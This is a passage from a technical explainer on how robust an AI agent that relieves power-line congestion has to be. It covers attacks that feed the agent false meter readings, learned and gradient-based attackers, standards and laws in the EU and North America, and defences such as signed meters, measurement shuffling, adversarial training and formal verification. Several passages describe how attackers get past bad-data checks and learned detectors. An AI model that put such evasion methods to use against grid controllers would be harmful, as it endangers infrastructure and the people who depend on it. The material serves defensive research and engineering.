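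A limit based on what people notice means little when a program checks the data. Grid measurements also constrain one another, whereas pixels can vary almost independently. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) describes attacks in which researchers had to make the output of standard image methods satisfy physical constraints.

The same percentage error can also be trivial for one measurement and dangerous for another. Suppose voltage must stay between 95% and 105% of its normal value. A 5% error can make a harmful 110% look like an acceptable 104.5%. The same error on a 100 MW flow is 5 MW, which the example line could carry for a while.

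An ℓ2 limit imposes a trade-off between the number of readings changed and the size of each change, which a real intruder doesn't face. Changing 40 readings by 2 MW each gives a norm of about 12.6 MW, and the same limit would allow a 12.6 MW change to one reading. Someone inside one substation can change two readings by 25 MW each but can't change the other 38. The norm of that change is about 35 MW, so the test would exclude the attack the intruder would use, while including changes to 38 meters they don't control.

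Finally, a small change in a grid reading can change the correct action, whereas a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. If the limit is 100 MW, the agent should do nothing at 99 MW and act at 101 MW. A requirement that forbade the agent to change its action when a reading moves by 2 MW would make it unable to respect any limit.

### Stability and reachability

The published standard in the same series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023), is about proving robustness mathematically. It defines stability as the extent to which a network's output stays the same when its inputs change. An engineer can check whether the output stays the same within a given range of inputs, or look for the largest range in which it does. For the congestion agent, a stability requirement might be that it chooses the same action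 whenever the readings are within 4% of the true values.

Stability suits a model that classifies faults, where each answer can be judged on its own. For a controller, it can reward the wrong behaviour, because an agent that never acts is perfectly stable, while one that switches harmlessly between two equally good ways of clearing an overload counts as unstable.

The number of changed actions is also a poor guide to the damage. One attacker that Tjhay and colleagues tested used reinforcement learning to choose when and how to interfere. It changed 53 of every 1,000 actions, and the agent then kept the grid running for less than 30% of its usual time. When random errors changed 27 of every 1,000 actions, the agent kept the grid running for more than 90% of its usual time. The stability measure gives the two cases similar scores, with about 95% and 97% of actions unchanged. The learned attacker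 could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, which bad-data detection might catch, so the experiment overstates what a stealthy attacker could do. It still shows that changing a small share of actions can make the grid fail much sooner.

Reachability, defined in the same ISO/IEC standard, is closer to what an operator needs. It describes whether the agent and its surroundings can ever reach a forbidden state over many steps. The standard's example is a neural network that must keep aircraft from colliding. For the congestion agent, the forbidden state would be a true flow above 100 MW for 15 minutes, and the starting states would be all those that satisfy the N-1 rule.

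To use reachability, an engineer needs a model of the grid that includes every choice open to an attacker. ISO/IEC describes surroundings that evolve either deterministically or at random, which leaves out an attacker who chooses the worst reading at each step. The model also needs a clock that counts minutes of overload, and it needs the fallback, because otherwise the analysis would end at a successful handover. Even then, the analysis shows only whether the grid can reach the forbidden state. A five-minute outage and a regional blackout would both count as failures, so the requirement needs a separate limit on loss.

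The number of possible sequences is another obstacle. If the attacker has only two options at each of the agent's 288 daily readings, there are about 5 × 10⁸⁶ different days to check. The draft of 24029-3 warns that sampling can miss the sequences that lead to failure, and that the likelihood of the missed ones is hard to estimate. A 15-minute overload spans only three readings, so a computer can check all eight sequences for each starting condition. Short windows miss slower attacks, such as draining the battery hours before the evening peak, so the starting conditions should include an empty battery.

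### Worst case, probability and recovery

The requirement so far is a worst-case one, because the system must withstand every attack in the set and fails if one succeeds. This form suits deliberate attacks if the set is small enough to search thoroughly. However, a test may find no successful attack only because the search was not thorough enough.

A probabilistic requirement allows some failures. For example, it might require the agent to keep the line within its limits in 99.9% of simulated days with random meter faults. This is reasonable for faults and bad weather, because their timing doesn't depend on when the agent is vulnerable, though confirming such a figure takes many tests. It is misleading for attacks, because an attacker can choose when to act. Suppose an attack using false data would succeed at only one in every 1,000 readings the agent receives. The attacker in the threat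 model has undetected access for three weeks, or 6,048 readings, and can expect about six opportunities. If the attacker can recognise one of them, success doesn't depend on chance.

A recovery requirement allows the agent to fail sometimes but limits what happens next. It suits attacks that no agent could withstand, such as the falsification of every measurement, and attacks that nobody thought to include in the set. Recovery, too, has to be measured in real time and physical units. Tjhay and colleagues measured it mainly by reward, and in one of their examples the reward took about 190 steps to reach its lowest point and another 110 to recover. At five minutes a step, that is 25 hours, but the reward doesn't show whether any line was overloaded for more than 15 minutes. The learned attacker even looked the mildest by one of their measures, the number of drops in reward per 1,000 steps,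 with 0.38 against 0.62 or more for the others. Recovery figures need to be reported alongside the number of times the grid failed.

An operator can use all three forms for one agent, each for the disturbances it suits:

| Disturbance | Form | Requirement for the congestion agent (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Any readings understated by up to 4% | Worst case | True flow stays at or below 100 MW, except for up to 15 minutes in any hour after a line fails |
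| Two readings from one substation changed by any amount | Worst case with handover | Fallback in control within 6 minutes; true flow back under 100 MW within 15 |
| Random meter and communication faults | Probabilistic | No overload longer than 15 minutes in 99.9% of simulated days |
| All measurements false or missing | Recovery | No more than 100 MWh unserved; all customers reconnected within two hours |

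The requirement in the last row applies mostly to relays, operators and manual procedures. It requires the agent only to give up control when told to.

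## What laws and standards require

Laws already require grid operators to secure their control systems, and the European Union has adopted AI-specific duties that start in December 2027. Operators still have to write their own requirements, such as "true flow back under 100 MW within 15 minutes". At the end of 2026, the binding rules include the EU's NIS2 directive and electricity network code, part of its Cyber Resilience Act and, in North America, the standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary. The IEC 62443 industrial security standards are also voluntary, unless a contract or a national rule makes them compulsory.

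### When AI is "high-risk" in the EU

The strictest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists these systems, including AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, explains that a safety component directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure or people's health and safety, but the infrastructure can function without it.

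In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition. A system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that only optimise performance, improve efficiency or automate a task do not qualify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples for each sector:

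| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as load distribution or shutdown | Forecasting demand or imbalances, warning of likely outages, monitoring networks for cyberattacks |
| Water | Sensing pressure, predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting when pipelines need maintenance |
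| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that detect problems but cannot intervene |

Most of the AI that grid operators run today therefore falls outside the high-risk rules. The most debatable exclusion is the imbalance forecast. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could lead to poor dispatch and affect grid stability, but excludes imbalance forecasting because the link to harm is indirect. ERCOT's pricing errors show that an indirect link to harm can involve only a few steps.

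A small difference in use can also decide whether a system is high-risk. Anomaly detection is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions, but not if it flags anomalies for an operator to check, and one control-room tool could do both. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the category a "narrow gateway" because a system must meet several conditions at once. The examples are based on the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, two months before the definition changed, so some of them may change too.

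None of the electricity examples involves an AI that sends commands to the grid, as the congestion agent does. The closest comparison is a system that adjusts traffic lights, which the Commission treats as high-risk because it directly prevents physical harm. On that reasoning, an agent that stops lines from overheating would be high-risk too. But its supplier could present the same agent as optimisation, a way to make fuller use of line capacity, and say that the relay is the real safety component. An operator should read the supplier's statement of intended purpose before buying, and shouldn't treat "not high-risk" as evidence that a misled agent would do little harm.

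### Article 15 and its delay

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The provider must declare the system's accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. For robustness, the system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Backup or fail-safe plans can help with this. A system that keeps learning in operation also needs protection against feedback loops, in which its biased outputs distort its later inputs.

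The cybersecurity part is closer to the congestion agent's threat model. The system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

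Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to tell users what levels of robustness and cybersecurity they tested. Users would therefore learn whether a provider had tested the system against two coordinated false readings or only against random noise. But neither Article 13 nor Article 15, which requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity, sets a minimum, so a provider can disclose a weak test and argue that it was appropriate.

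These duties fall mainly on the provider. A grid operator that trains its own agent and puts it into service under its own name becomes the provider. An operator that buys one is a "deployer", with lighter duties such as following the provider's instructions and monitoring the system.

The duties for infrastructure apply from 2 December 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the date is fixed and does not depend on whether technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't plan on a further extension. A system already in service by then comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An operator that installs a high-risk congestion agent in November 2027 could run it for years outside Article 15. Retraining the agent on newer data might not count as a significant change, but giving it control of more breakers probably would.

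### The missing standards

The European Union gave late standards as one reason for the delay. Companies want these standards because a provider that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers. A standard is harmonised once the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports the first such publication for the AI Act. The standard, EN 18286, took effect for this purpose on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). It covers a provider's quality management, a separate duty under Article 17, so a provider with excellent procedures could still sell an agent that two false readings can defeat.

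The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard meant to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15, prEN 18282 (CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The draft went out for a 12-week ballot on 7 May, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry (ISS's *naSRPS EN 18282:2026*, 2026). A companion draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), dates from the same month.

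The cybersecurity draft covers how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each attack in Article 15. It also has clauses on poisoning tests, adversarial tests, red-team exercises and what testers should assume the attacker knows. The clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, which leaves little room for limits specific to power lines or water pumps. A provider that can't reasonably use a technique may substitute another and justify the choice in its documentation.

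The draft could leave a gap for grid controllers in two ways. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, but the false reading that hides an overload on the example line is 25 MW too low, which may not count as small. It also excludes conventional cybersecurity, and a supplier might argue that this exclusion covers meter tampering. The draft also uses the broader term "model evasion", which may close the gap, but an operator should still check that the supplier's tests include large, coordinated false readings.

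### EU cybersecurity law

The EU's NIS2 directive applies, through each country's law, to most medium-sized and large companies in electricity, gas, district heating and water. These companies must manage the risks to their computer systems with measures that include incident handling, backups and supplier security. The list of measures has no separate entry for AI, but an AI agent in a control centre is part of the systems the company must protect.

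NIS2 also sets reporting deadlines for significant incidents: an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The first two run from when the company becomes aware of the incident. If staff mistake an attack for an honest error, as they first did at the smaller Polish heat plant, those two periods may not start for a long time. Arthur Cox reports that EU governments have agreed a position on simplifying cyber reporting, so the procedure may change.

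The electricity network code on cybersecurity, Regulation 2024/1366, has been in force since June 2024 and concerns electricity flows between countries. It ranks companies by how much a cyberattack on them could disrupt those flows. "High-impact" companies must apply a minimum set of controls, and "critical-impact" companies must apply a stricter set. The ranking does not determine how large a disturbance a company's controller must withstand.

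The EU Cyber Resilience Act binds manufacturers of hardware and software that can connect to a network, including industrial controllers with remote monitoring, according to Mondaq's *Does The EU Cyber Resilience Act Apply To Your Product?* It also covers cloud services that a product needs to work, so it probably covers the vendor clouds behind many home batteries and solar inverters. Manufacturers must keep a software bill of materials and provide security updates for at least five years in most cases, and longer for a SCADA component that stays in use for 15 to 20 years.

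Most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's infrastructure duties. The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours started earlier, in September 2026. A high-risk product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers it. The product must still meet Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements separately.

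The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover software that a company writes for its own use and never sells. If a utility trains its own agent to manage grid congestion and describes it as an optimisation tool, Article 15 of the AI Act may not apply either. The utility would then be subject mostly to the general duties of NIS2 and the network code.

### North America

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards bind companies that own or run the bulk power system, roughly the high-voltage grid and large power stations. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission enforces them. Whether the standards cover a computer depends on what it can affect, so they can apply to AI without naming it. The main criterion is whether the computer's failure or misuse could harm the reliable operation of the bulk grid within 15 minutes. The closed-loop congestion agent would probably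 meet it, since it can cause an overload or fail to respond to one in that time, but a model that forecasts next week's demand probably would not.

According to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq (2026), AI that interacts with OT must comply with three of these standards in particular:

- **CIP-005** requires an electronic perimeter around critical systems. A supplier can't simply keep an open connection from its cloud to the agent.
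- **CIP-007** covers day-to-day security, such as patches, malicious software, accounts and logs.
- **CIP-010** covers configuration changes and vulnerability assessments. Staff must authorise and document changes and check that the security controls still work.

CIP-010 is a poor fit for frequently updated models. If an operator retrains the agent every week and each new version takes three working days to test, approve and document, the work takes 156 working days a year, most of one engineer's time. The standard is even harder to apply to an agent that learns continuously, because there is no finished version to approve. This workload isn't a good reason to exempt AI, because a new model can behave differently under attack even if its average performance improves. An operator that cannot examine 52 versions a year should retrain less often.

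An operator can also follow the change procedure without examining the right thing. If its records list only software versions and open ports, they will look the same after someone replaces the agent's weights. The operator needs to treat the weights as part of the configuration and repeat the attack tests when the weights change. The law firm also considers it an open question whether a violation caused by an AI's decision carries the same risk of penalties as one caused by a person's.

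CIP largely leaves out local distribution networks, which are mainly the states' responsibility, so it usually would not cover the 40 home batteries that could overload one transformer. As of August 2026, no state utility commission had issued guidance on utilities' operational use of AI, and only Arizona had opened a formal examination, according to Mondaq. The Arizona Corporation Commission asked electricity, gas and water utilities how they use AI in forecasting, procurement and planning, and expected to hold a workshop in October. The examination may show where utilities use AI models, but it has not yet produced guidance on how to protect them.

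### What CISA and its partners advise

The December 2025 guidance from CISA, Australia's ASD and their partners is more specific about AI in control systems than any of the binding rules, but it is voluntary. It has four principles: understand AI, consider whether AI suits the particular OT use, establish governance and assurance, and build in oversight and failsafes. The second principle includes asking whether an established, simpler tool would do the job. That means comparing the congestion agent with a conventional optimisation program before comparing it with other agents.

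Operators should test in stages, starting on infrastructure built for tests, where simple simulations allow quick repetition. They then move to realistic systems that are not in production. This stage includes hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect real control devices to a simulated grid. Operators should continue testing in production only after sufficient testing on these realistic systems. CISA does not define "sufficient", so operators need their own pass criteria for each stage.

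CISA also advises operators to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. This is harder when the example line is overloaded, because getting approval uses up part of the 15-minute allowance. One compromise is to let the agent make small, reversible changes alone, such as discharging the battery by up to 10 MW, but require approval for switching a line. The guidance supports this, since it recommends using safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors to decide when a person should step in.

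Finally, operators should set thresholds for reverting to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety limits. CISA lets them choose the values. In its worked example, a fictional tool that predicts generator failures has targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but the only limit on erroneous alarms is that they be "rare". An operator that copied this example would have no clear threshold for switching the tool off.

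### IEC 62443 and a proposed framework for AI

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for securing industrial control systems. Engineers divide a plant into zones with similar security needs and choose a target level for each zone. The levels describe the attacker:

| Security level | Protection against |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills |
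| 3 | Deliberate attack with sophisticated means, moderate resources and skills specific to control systems |
| 4 | The same skills as level 3, with extensive resources and high motivation |

This scale is more useful than the word "appropriate" because a buyer can ask for level 3 and an assessor can check the controls it requires. But the scale relies partly on the attacker's skill, and AI has made skill a poor limit on what attackers can do.

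The levels also describe how well a zone keeps intruders out and limits what they can do. They do not describe how a learned controller behaves when its data is false. IEC 62443 requires control systems to validate their inputs, but the false 85 MW reading would pass a check of format and range. A poisoned model from an authorised supplier could enter even a level 4 zone.

The Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E), published in April 2026, is one proposal to fill such gaps. Rana, in *AI Governance · OT/ICS Security · Critical Infrastructure*, describes it as 111 controls in 11 domains for AI on the bulk grid. The framework maps these controls to the CIP standards, IEC 62443, MITRE ATLAS and two general frameworks for managing AI, NIST's AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. A second paper, from May, compares the controls with the CIP standards to find what those standards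 miss. An operator could use the mapping to extend its existing compliance work to AI without starting a separate programme. No regulator requires AAIGF-E, and the number of controls does not measure how well an agent can withstand attack.

### How much robustness is enough?

| Text | Whom it binds | What it requires | Measurable threshold for robustness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI, from 2 December 2027 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No; the provider discloses the levels it tested |
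| Draft prEN 18282 | Nobody yet | Measures and tests against AI-specific attacks | Acceptance criteria, but probably no limits for each sector |
| NIS2 | Most medium-sized and large energy and water companies, through national law | Risk management and incident reports | No; only reporting deadlines |
| Electricity network code | High-impact and critical-impact companies | Minimum or stricter security controls | No; the thresholds decide who must comply |
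| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected products, mostly from 11 December 2027 | Secure design, updates, vulnerability reports | No |
| NERC CIP | Owners and operators of the bulk power system | Perimeters, system security, change control | No; the 15-minute criterion decides what is covered |
| December 2025 guidance | Nobody | Staged tests, human oversight, a way back to non-AI systems | No; operators set their own |
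| IEC 62443 | Nobody, unless a contract or law adopts it | Controls matched to a security level | Four levels of protection, none for an AI's behaviour |
| AAIGF-E | Nobody | 111 governance controls for AI | Controls, not physical limits |

The last column supports the common complaint that the rules require robustness without specifying how much. One supplier might test the congestion agent against random errors of 2 MW, and another against any change to two readings. Both could call their product appropriately robust, and a regulator would struggle to prove the first supplier wrong.

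Defenders of the current approach reply that thresholds must be set for each system. CEN-CENELEC takes this view in the cybersecurity draft, which ties the effectiveness of any measure to the system's data, scale and surroundings. On the example line, a reading that is 25 MW too low does no harm when the display shows 60 MW, because the true 85 MW is still within the N-1 limit. When the display shows 85 MW, the same error hides an overload. A law that allowed errors of up to 25 MW, or up to 10%, would be too strict for some lines and too lax for others. The ISO/IEC work on neural networks also leaves the thresholds to each organisation.

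A regulator could set a common test for AI even though the numerical limits differ from line to line. Grid operators already have such a test for equipment failures, the N-1 rule, which has the same wording for every line but takes the limit in megawatts from each line's own rating. A similar rule for AI could require that, whatever false data one substation sends, the grid stays within its physical limits or the fallback takes over in time. Each operator would then calculate what that means for its own lines.

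Such a rule would be harder to apply than N-1. Engineers can list every line and simulate its loss, but estimating how many substations one attacker could control requires some judgement. The regulator would have to set that number and revise it after incidents. Even so, an assessor could check the result, which isn't possible when a rule requires only what is "appropriate".

Operators can write security tests into the purchase contract without waiting for a regulator. The contract can specify the attacks to test, the physical limits the system must stay within and how quickly it must switch to its fallback. It can also require the supplier to repeat the tests with every new version of the model.

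## Making the controller harder to mislead

To help the congestion agent withstand any attacks its contract specifies, engineers can add defences where data arrives, inside the model, and where commands go out to the equipment. Several of these defences rely on the same measurements, so one false reading can defeat more than one.

### Checking the inputs

A secured meter adds a digital signature to each reading, which exposes any change made on the way. Securing every meter is expensive, but protecting one line may take very few. For the six meters around the example line, an engineer can calculate which of the 15 possible pairs could hide an overload if both meters were falsified. If only three pairs could, and all three include the same meter, securing that meter blocks them all. The signing key has to be inside the meter, because if the substation's computer does the signing, an intruder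 who controls that computer can sign false readings.

An independent sensor measures the same danger in a different way. A sag or temperature sensor on the example line would show that the conductor is too hot even if both flow meters at the substation had been falsified. It reacts slowly because the conductor takes minutes to heat up, and it can miss an excessive current when wind cools the line. If the sensor reports through the same substation network, it is no longer independent, because an intruder there can falsify its readings along with the flow readings.

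Consistency tests need no new hardware. The residual test compares readings taken at the same moment, but other tests can compare readings over time. If the example line's neighbour fails, the example line should pick up about 30 MW, so a reading that stays flat is suspicious. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* cites a detector by Isozaki and colleagues that checks voltages across locations and over time on networks with a lot of solar power.

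An attacker can get past a test for sudden changes by falsifying readings gradually. If the error grows by at most 2 MW per reading, hiding 25 MW takes 13 readings. That is a little over an hour, and the attacker in the threat model has three weeks to do it.

Learned anomaly detectors look for patterns that nobody has written as rules. *Trustworthiness of Deep Learning Under Adversarial Attacks in Power Systems* (2025) describes one by Sayghe and colleagues that recognised adversarial inputs from several attack methods on a 14-bus grid. The same paper criticises researchers for usually testing a single attack method and ignoring combinations. Learned detectors are also vulnerable to adversarial inputs themselves. An attacker with a copy of the detector can search for readings that mislead the agent and look normal to the detector.

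False alarms limit how sensitive any detector can be. The congestion agent takes 8,640 readings in a 30-day month, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of normal readings raises about 86 false alarms. The requirement allowed one unnecessary handover a month. Waiting for two suspicious readings in a row would cut false alarms to about one a month, if the errors are independent, but it would use another five minutes of the 15-minute allowance.

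### Making the attacker's knowledge go stale

An attacker who coordinates false readings needs an accurate model of the grid. Moving-target defence changes the grid so that this model goes out of date. The operator might switch some lines, or use a device to alter a line's impedance, its opposition to alternating current. State estimation then uses the new values, but the attacker's false readings still fit the old ones.

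Small impedance changes expose only large falsifications. In the triangle of three lines, raising the A–C line's impedance by 10% turns the attacker's matched 15 MW falsifications into a mismatch of 1.5 MW, well within the test's tolerance. The impedance would have to rise by about a third to expose them. A change that large pushes real power onto other lines, which costs money or uses up their margins. The attacker can also relearn the grid from recorded measurements, so the operator has to keep changing the impedances.

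A related approach shuffles the labels on the grid's measurements instead of changing the grid itself. *ROAM* (Haider, Mali and colleagues, 2026) applies it to phasor measurement units (PMUs), sensors that report voltage and current 30 to 60 times a second. A device called a data concentrator collects readings from several PMUs and forwards them to the control centre. In ROAM, the concentrator swaps the sensors' identities before forwarding the data, and the control centre swaps them back. An attacker who intercepts the data between the two and tries to lower one line's reading changes some other reading instead. The false readings are no longer consistent with each other, so ordinary bad-data detection has a better chance of catching them.

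The control centre can restore the order in under 2 milliseconds if it shares a secret number, or seed, with the concentrator. Without the seed, a learned model predicts each sensor's reading and a solver matches the actual readings to the predictions, which took about 90 milliseconds on a 14-bus grid. ROAM divides the sensors between the two methods because relying on the seed alone is risky. Haider and colleagues count an attack as stealthy if it hits the intended sensor and escapes detection. With no shuffling, 31% of attacks were stealthy. Shuffling 20% of the sensors with a seed the attacker had stolen raised the share to 46%, because unshuffling with that seed put some false readings back where the attacker wanted them.

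Haider and colleagues trained two reinforcement-learning defenders, one with a deep Q-network (DQN) and one with PPO. Every three seconds, the defender decides how many sensors to shuffle, which ones, and how to restore them. They then trained an attacker that could see the state of the grid and the defender's latest settings, but not which sensors the defender had shuffled. The table compares a fixed set of test attacks with the trained attacker. Estimation error is the relative error in the readings the attacker targeted.

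| Grid | Defender | Stealthy: fixed attacks | Stealthy: trained attacker | Error: fixed attacks | Error: trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | DQN | 2.16% | 2.57% | 15% | 38% |
| 14-bus | PPO | 4.86% | 4.26% | 30% | 39% |
| 57-bus | DQN | 2.91% | 1.78% | 32% | 58% |
| 57-bus | PPO | 3.17% | 2.60% | 20% | 39% |
| 118-bus | DQN | 1.70% | 1.14% | 5% | 21% |
| 118-bus | PPO | 1.05% | 1.15% | 18% | 19% |

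Few attacks went undetected, but the trained attacker distorted the readings much more. On the 118-bus grid, the DQN defender's error roughly quadrupled, although the paper's conclusions put the largest increase at 2.6 times. PPO had lower error on the two larger grids, but the comparison favours it because the attacker trained only against the DQN defender in the last round. A detected attack that leaves the flows 21% wrong is still a problem for the congestion agent, so someone has to supply better readings or hand control to the fallback.

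The detection rate reached 83% on a test bench with one real phasor measurement unit (PMU) and 18 simulated ones, compared with more than 90% in simulation. After each reshuffle, the new labels took effect after a gap of about 78 milliseconds on average and 383 milliseconds at worst.

ROAM would do little against the attacker in the congestion agent's threat model, who starts inside a substation. Someone who alters a reading before it reaches the concentrator knows which sensor it came from, and shuffling it afterwards doesn't hide that. Haider and colleagues include the link between sensor and concentrator in their threat model, but the design seems to protect mainly the link after the concentrator. They also exclude an attacker who can work out the full shuffle within one PMU frame, which lasts at most 33 milliseconds. The congestion agent's threat model sets no limit on the attacker's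 computing power, so a defence for the agent can't rely on that exclusion.

### Training against an attacker

If a false reading gets through, the outcome depends on how the agent responds. Adversarial training prepares it by including attacks in the training.

Early work on grid agents used opponents that disconnect lines. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) proposed training agents against a fixed opponent, and found that some of the agents trained adversarially began to act preventively. Pan and colleagues trained the opponent too, using reinforcement learning. Their opponent could disconnect a line every 50 steps, choosing from about a sixth of the lines. They then used this opponent to retrain an agent that had won a 2020 competition. Each test lasted up to 864 five-minute steps, or three days.

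| Opponent used in training | Steps survived, no attack | Steps survived, learned attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 46 |
| Random disconnections | 746 | 24 |
| Learned attacker | 864 | 333 |

The retrained agent lasted nearly 28 hours under attack, up from less than four, and also did better when nobody attacked. Training against random disconnections gave no protection against the learned attacker, so a weak opponent in training is of little use. Pan and colleagues also found that an attacker trained against the winning agent cut another team's agent from 451 steps to 98, so keeping the model secret is a weak defence.

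These opponents changed the grid and left the readings true. To train for false readings, the 2026 voltage-control study uses a decision problem with five parts, written (S, A, Ξ, r, p):

- S is the set of possible grid states, and A is the set of actions.
- Ξ(s) is the set of false states the attacker may show when the true state is s.
- r is the reward, and p describes how the grid moves from one state to the next.

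At each step, the attacker picks a false state from Ξ(s) and the agent chooses an action based on it, but the grid responds according to its true state. Ξ(s) therefore defines the threat model used in training. If it allows only small changes, the agent never practises against large ones.

A Q-network learns a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. The ordinary update sets this value to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′:

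Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over all next actions a′, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The modified update replaces the next state with the false version the attacker would show, s′_adv:

Q(s, a) = r + γ Q(s′_adv, a*)

Here a* is the action that looks best in the false state. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the congestion agent can either wait or discharge the battery. Waiting gives a reward of 0 and leads to a state worth 10, or 4 in its false version. Discharging gives a reward of −2 and leads to a state worth 9, or 8 in its false version. Under the ordinary update, waiting has a value of 9 and discharging has a value of 6.1, so the agent waits. Under the modified update, the values are 3.6 and 5.2, so the agent discharges the battery and is less exposed to the next false reading.

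This update is a simplification, because it uses the value of the false state, while the physical harm depends on how the misled controller's action affects the true state.

The researchers compared two ways of finding the false state. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes all the voltage readings in one step, in the directions that push the agent towards the action it rates worst. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 20 smaller steps and keeps every reading within the allowed limit. Both methods could change each reading by up to 10% of normal voltage. The agent controlled inverters, capacitors, transformers and batteries on a simulated 123-bus network with 20 solar systems, acting once an hour. Attacks began after 1,000 of the 9,000 training episodes, so that the agent could first learn normal operation.

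The table gives average rewards and total voltage violations over 50 simulated days. A violation means a voltage more than 5% from normal.

| Attack used in training | Reward, no attack | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −7.11 | −23.34; 3,000 violations | −19.96; 5,437 violations |
| FGSM | −6.88 | −9.43; no violations | −10.35; 257 violations |
| PGD | −6.73 | −9.16; no violations | −8.49; no violations |

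Training the agent against PGD attacks removed every violation under both PGD and FGSM attacks and slightly improved its normal performance. For the agent without this training, FGSM reduced reward more, but PGD caused almost twice as many violations, so reward was again a poor guide to physical harm.

The results are encouraging, but part of the improvement may come from better training in general, because the untrained agent was a weak baseline, with 650 violations even without an attack. The researchers tested the agent only against the two attack methods used in training, not against an attacker who studied the finished agent to find a new one. Wu and colleagues cite work showing that neural networks with state-of-the-art defences can still be defeated by more sophisticated attacks, and that adversarial training usually takes a lot of computing. The 10% limit also excludes the larger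 falsifications in the congestion agent's threat model, and training cannot help against false readings that exactly match those of a healthy grid.

### Proving what the model will do

Tests try one input at a time. Formal verification calculates limits on a network's output for every input in a range. Take a tiny network that scores how urgently the agent should act on the example line:

score = max(0, x − 100) − max(0, x − 110)

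Here x is the displayed flow in megawatts, and the agent acts if the score is above 2. The operation max(0, …), called a ReLU, is a standard building block of neural networks. Does the agent act on every reading from 105 to 115 MW?

The simplest method tracks the range of each part separately. The first ReLU lies between 5 and 15 and the second between 0 and 5, so the score is at least 5 − 5 = 0, which proves nothing. This bound is lower than the score's true minimum because it combines the first ReLU's value at 105 MW with the second's at 115 MW, and x can't be both.

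Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe a verifier that avoids much of this error. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines and keeps the result as a formula in x. In this range, the first ReLU equals x − 100 and the second is at most 0.5x − 52.5. The score is therefore at least 0.5x − 47.5, which is 5 at 105 MW and higher in the rest of the range, so the agent always acts. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the range into smaller pieces and recalculates the bounds for each. It can process tens of thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor.

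An older method is exact but slower. It assigns each ReLU a binary variable, and an optimisation program searches for an input that changes the network's answer. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, used it to produce what they believed were the first such guarantees for power systems. Their networks classified operating points as safe or unsafe under rules such as N-1. On a 14-bus grid, they proved for more than 99% of test cases that changing the inputs by up to 1% of their range could not alter the answer. On a 162-bus grid, they proved that one network classifies every operating point as unsafe when all its inputs are in the bottom 65.2% of their range. The true boundary was 66.2%, so the network was off by one percentage point.

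The 162-bus result also showed how slow these proofs can be. The network had 400 ReLUs, and the solver found no answer within 50 minutes. Removing 80% of the network's connections hardly affected its accuracy, and the proof then took 22 seconds.

These proofs establish that a network's answer stays the same over a whole region of inputs, but that answer can still be wrong. When a proof fails, the search returns the input that made it fail, which engineers can use for training. Adding 1,152 such examples to the training data for a 9-bus grid raised accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%.

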